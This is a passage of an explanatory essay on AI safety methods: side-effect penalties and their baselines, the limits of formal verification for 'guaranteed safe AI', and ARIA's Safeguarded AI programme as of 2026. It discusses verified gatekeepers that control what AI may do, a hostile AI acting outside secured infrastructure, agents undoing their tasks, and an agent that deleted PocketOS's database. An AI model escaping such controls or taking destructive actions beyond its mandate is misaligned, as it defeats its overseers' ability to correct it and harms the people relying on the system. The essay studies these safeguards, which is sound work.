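The construction also needs a simulator that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing, and the experiments used a perfect one. Computing the exact measure requires knowing how easily the agent can get from every state to every other. A world described by four yes-or-no facts has 16 states and 256 pairs of states, while one described by 30 has more than a billion billion pairs. In three small grid worlds, the method avoided the bad behaviour each was designed to provoke, but Krakovna and colleagues say the exact version isn't practical for anything more complex.

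Even with a perfect simulator, the method can miss a delayed effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to leave the house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the method simulates it doing nothing afterwards, which ends with a broken vase, so the agent is penalized. It has to accept this penalty to do its task. Once it is outside, the open door and broken vase are part of the default outcome, so closing the door earns it nothing. It walks to the shop and the vase breaks.

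The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start. In that world, the agent stays at home with the door closed and the vase intact, so it has a reason to close the door behind it. But under the same baseline, the other agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline encourages agents to close the door without also encouraging them to undo their task. Undoing a change after a long delay can itself do damage because, as *Low impact agency (2023)* points out, people may have made decisions that rely on the change by then.

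The 2020 experiments tested immediate side effects, such as pushing a box into a corner from which the agent can't retrieve it, and didn't include the door. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent without a penalty caused three side effects per run. A neural-network approximation of the new method reduced this to about one, while the exact method ran out of memory.

Doing nothing also has to be a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the simulation forbids any further action. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. A safety filter could simulate its fallback policy, which the agent would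 follow after an override.

Lindner and colleagues describe another problem that gets worse over long periods. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes details such as the weather, so a penalty based on comparing two particular futures applies to everything the agent does. If the designer lowers the penalty enough to let the agent act, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes might help, since a short walk hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. In 2021, however, nobody had yet developed a working method for this.

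Comparing an agent's action with doing nothing can miss diffuse harm altogether. Suppose 2,000 agents each release one barrel of waste into a river, and the fish die once the river contains 1,000 barrels. If any one agent had done nothing, the fish would still have died, so by this comparison no agent caused harm. The simple definition of harm in an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has the same problem, because it depends on whether a different action would have led to a better outcome. The appendix mentions that the full theory of causation is more complicated. A specification for the river would need to limit the total waste from all the agents, much as an exchange can respond to the combined trades of many brokers.

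### What the proof covers

A correct proof establishes that the system is safe in the model, but it doesn't cover effects that occur through a route the model leaves out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, one commenter illustrates this with software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but it is far harder to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That proof would need a description of the server and every other system the program might reach.

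The proof also covers only a limited period. Suppose an agent works for 30 days, its actions can take up to 90 days to cause harm, and the proof covers 30 days. It then covers the first day's actions for almost a month and the last day's for only a few hours. To cover the full 90 days after every action, it has to extend to day 120. At one step an hour, that is 2,880 steps, and with the earlier error rate the formula allows a 94% chance that the model is wrong somewhere. The log-based certificates of Baheri and Wei have a similar gap, since they count only what happens before the agent's last call.

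Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This reduces the number of actions to check, but not how long each action's effects must be checked for. If that period is 90 days, an agent that works for one day would still need a proof covering 91 days.

### Can anyone build good enough models?

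In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody will have strong guarantees about AI in the physical world in the near term. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. The essay's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus is harmless, a verifier would need to simulate years of its effects in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson thinks it would be even harder to prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, because nobody knows in advance who will read the answer or where they will post it.

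Dickson also points to the limits of proofs that engineers already use. Formal verification helped show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only around a fifth of the risk, so eliminating software faults entirely would lower the failure rate to about 40%. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise considers the biological models far beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

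Defenders reply that many useful guarantees don't need such models. One reader of Dickson's essay objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their easier early projects include a DNA machine that can't produce certain known pathogens. The machine only has to compare each order with a list before it makes anything, so it doesn't have to predict harm that might appear months later, but it will miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. However, the same paper also describes a more ambitious system that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection does apply to that.

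Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, answers in the LessWrong discussion that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He prioritizes infrastructure that AI systems can't attack successfully, such as secure software and chips. Another participant replies that a hostile AI could act outside that infrastructure.

Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, usually less openly. They add that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is stronger for deliberate harm than for accidents,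 which can result from an AI's wrong predictions. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so because it had guessed wrongly about Railway's storage.

A preference for reversible actions would reduce the need for long forecasts, since people could correct more of the model's mistakes. But the preference has to account for degrees of irreversibility. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent given a simple reward for being able to return to the starting state avoided breaking a vase when it could walk around it. When the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin, the agent lost that reward by taking the step and caused as many side effects as an agent without the reward. The methods that measure how many options remain still gave the agent a reason to avoid further side effects.

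### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed it. Under its original 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

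The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that a team dedicated to training AI for the programme had become much less valuable, because many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. Ammann, who took over as director, attributes the change to faster AI progress and the declining prospects of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers.

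The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. This work suits formal proof because engineers can describe a program exactly. As a precedent, Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

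AI may now make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann expects that as this happens, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Dickson likewise expected AI to help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world.

By early December 2026, ARIA had not announced any demonstration of an AI system certified against effects delayed by weeks or months. The closest project concerns pharmaceutical supply chains, where a decision can lead to a shortage much later. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and begun working with companies on applications.

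For epidemics, the climate and the economy, Ammann says the goal is models that experts can inspect and combine more easily, "not certified autonomy". Verification in these areas may have to test for consistency instead of correctness. A verifier could then show that two parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, but not that a real epidemic would follow the model.
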